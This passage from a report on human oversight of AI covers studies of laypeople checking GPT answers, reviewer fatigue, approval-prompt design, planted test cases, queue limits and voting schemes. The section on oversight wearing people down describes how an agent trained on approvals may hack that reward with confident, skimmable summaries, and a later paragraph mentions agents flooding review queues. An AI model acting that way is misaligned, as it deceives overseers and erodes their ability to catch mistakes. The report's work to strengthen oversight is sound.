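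The reanalysis is only suggestive, since people may have sent more messages about harder questions. The pattern did not appear on a second task, with questions about long stories that people had no time to finish reading.

In the first of their own two experiments, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult two-choice questions after talking with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). People who also saw AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

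People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time." Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

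GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. They spent 20 minutes researching each question, about 1,700 hours in total, and did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

On questions that GPT-4 got wrong, people's confidence in its answer rose when they read it and rose again after they did the research. It rose less than on questions that GPT-4 got right, so the research provided some information, but not enough to change many verdicts. Several people said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI, and one wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards" its answer. Failing to find a mistake is good evidence that there is none only if the search would probably have found one, and a layperson with 20 minutes may have little chance of spotting an error in an answer about surgery. The AI's suggestions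 were not much help, as experts thought only 39% of those for the wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson toward the right one.

The models were old, the questions had only two possible answers, and the human judges were not experts. Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about more elaborate methods of oversight. But the conditions resemble a common kind of escalation, where a generalist receives a hard case along with the AI judge's verdict. A developer should compare this arrangement with accepting the AI's answer, because a comparison with unaided people can make it look successful even when the human review doesn't improve on that answer.

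### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so the person starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting any code that passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, the person also gets less practice and gradually loses the skill needed to recognize mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators of more capable systems are less prepared for the rare emergencies those systems can't handle.

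If a developer trains an agent by treating approvals as a sign of good work, the agent is rewarded even when a tired reviewer approves carelessly. It may then learn to hack this reward, as it might with an AI judge, by writing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careless approval more likely, so the next round of training rewards them again.

Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Anthropic's trial supports the claim that attention declines within a session, though Pesenti and colleagues found no decline over 150 images. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim that skill declines over months or years on research into earlier kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early studies of people using language models. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, also worried about losing their skills, but their worry doesn't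 show that their skills declined. The training loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues present only as a possibility.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned not to trust every search result. They argue that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize a step in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. In response to a second objection, that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem, they agree that these help but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and that no interface can fix an excessive workload.

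They propose a long list of remedies, which includes:

- having people record their own view before they see the AI's;
- grouping related actions so that people can review them together;
- planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them;
- requiring breaks and rotating people between tasks;
- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI;
- giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval.

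Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working toward the measure instead of the goal. They did not test the remedies, so evidence about which ones work has to come from other studies.

### Designing the human queue

#### Fewer and larger decisions

Hossain and colleagues' experiment is the best guide to what a larger decision should contain. They compared four versions of the approval prompt:

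| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version included a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," which let people compare the result with an instruction to send only totals. Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Organizing the information may have helped further, but the plausible range included no effect.

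People took about twice as long to answer the best prompt as the ordinary one, so in half an hour a person could answer 54 of the best prompts or 110 ordinary ones. The better prompts take no extra time overall if the developer can combine related actions in pairs or have an AI judge approve half of them.

People don't necessarily judge better when they get fewer prompts. In one of Yan's groups, an AI judge cleared eight harmless actions and people decided the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who decided all 18. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40% of the seven, mostly because they approved such actions when asked. Recruitment for that group continued after random assignment had ended, so its comparison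 with the other groups is not fully randomized.

#### Planted test cases

If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a developer can't learn from ordinary work whether a reviewer would notice it. Planting 20 harmless copies of dangerous requests among every 1,000 real ones adds 2% to the workload and lets the developer measure directly how often reviewers catch them. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted requests and also flag 12 real dangers. If planted and real dangers are equally hard to spot, there were about 20 real dangers and the reviewers missed about eight.

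The tests may also improve people's judgment. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform, where 20% of the unlabeled cells were cancerous. One image in three was a test with a known answer, and people learned right away whether they had gotten it right. When 50% of the test images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabeled images but raised more false alarms.

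Planted cases are especially useful because reviewers may not notice that their own reviewing is getting worse. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* realized only later that they had stopped checking. But the planted cases have to resemble real dangers, including subtle ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests.

#### Limits on queue length

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than reviewers can handle, and warns that it can begin unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails. Sending reviewers more requests can also waste money. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, each dangerous request that gets through costs $10,000, and a review costs $1. A reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous requests saves an average of $1.70 per review, which is more than the review costs. If a longer queue lowers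 the catch rate to 5%, the average saving falls to 50 cents, and the developer loses money by paying for more reviews.

The right limit on how many cases a person reviews depends on the task, since accuracy fell within 50 prompts in Anthropic's trial but did not fall over 150 galaxy images. A developer can set the limit at the point where reviewers start to miss more planted cases. It must also decide how to handle requests beyond the limit. Holding them until a reviewer is rested causes delay, but approving them automatically would reward an agent for flooding the queue.

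#### Several people on disputed cases

A majority vote helps only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If three people each have a probability p of being right and err independently, their majority is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p)

If three people judge a case independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when each person has an 80% chance of being right, but 35.2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. The students in Epping and colleagues' first experiment missed just over half of the rare cancerous cells, and larger groups missed even more.

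For ordinary labels, a developer can have two people judge each case and call in a third only when they disagree. This gives the same answers as always asking three. At 80% accuracy, the first two disagree on 32% of cases, so each case takes 2.32 judgments on average. At $2 per judgment, the cost per case falls from $6 to $4.64.

When an action could be dangerous, it is better to stop it if any reviewer objects. Three independent reviewers who each catch 40% of dangers would together catch 78%. They would also raise more false alarms. If each objected to 5% of safe actions, together they would stop about 14% of them. The gain will be smaller if the reviewers are all tired or have all read the same reassuring AI summary.

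Asking for probabilities can work better than either kind of vote. In the field experiment, groups of nine people giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells when a fifth of the test images were cancerous. Other groups gave probabilities. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities and then the group's. After these corrections, the miss rate was about 9% and the false alarm rate was only about 3%. The correction worked because people's estimates were consistently too low but were still usually higher for the cancerous cells.
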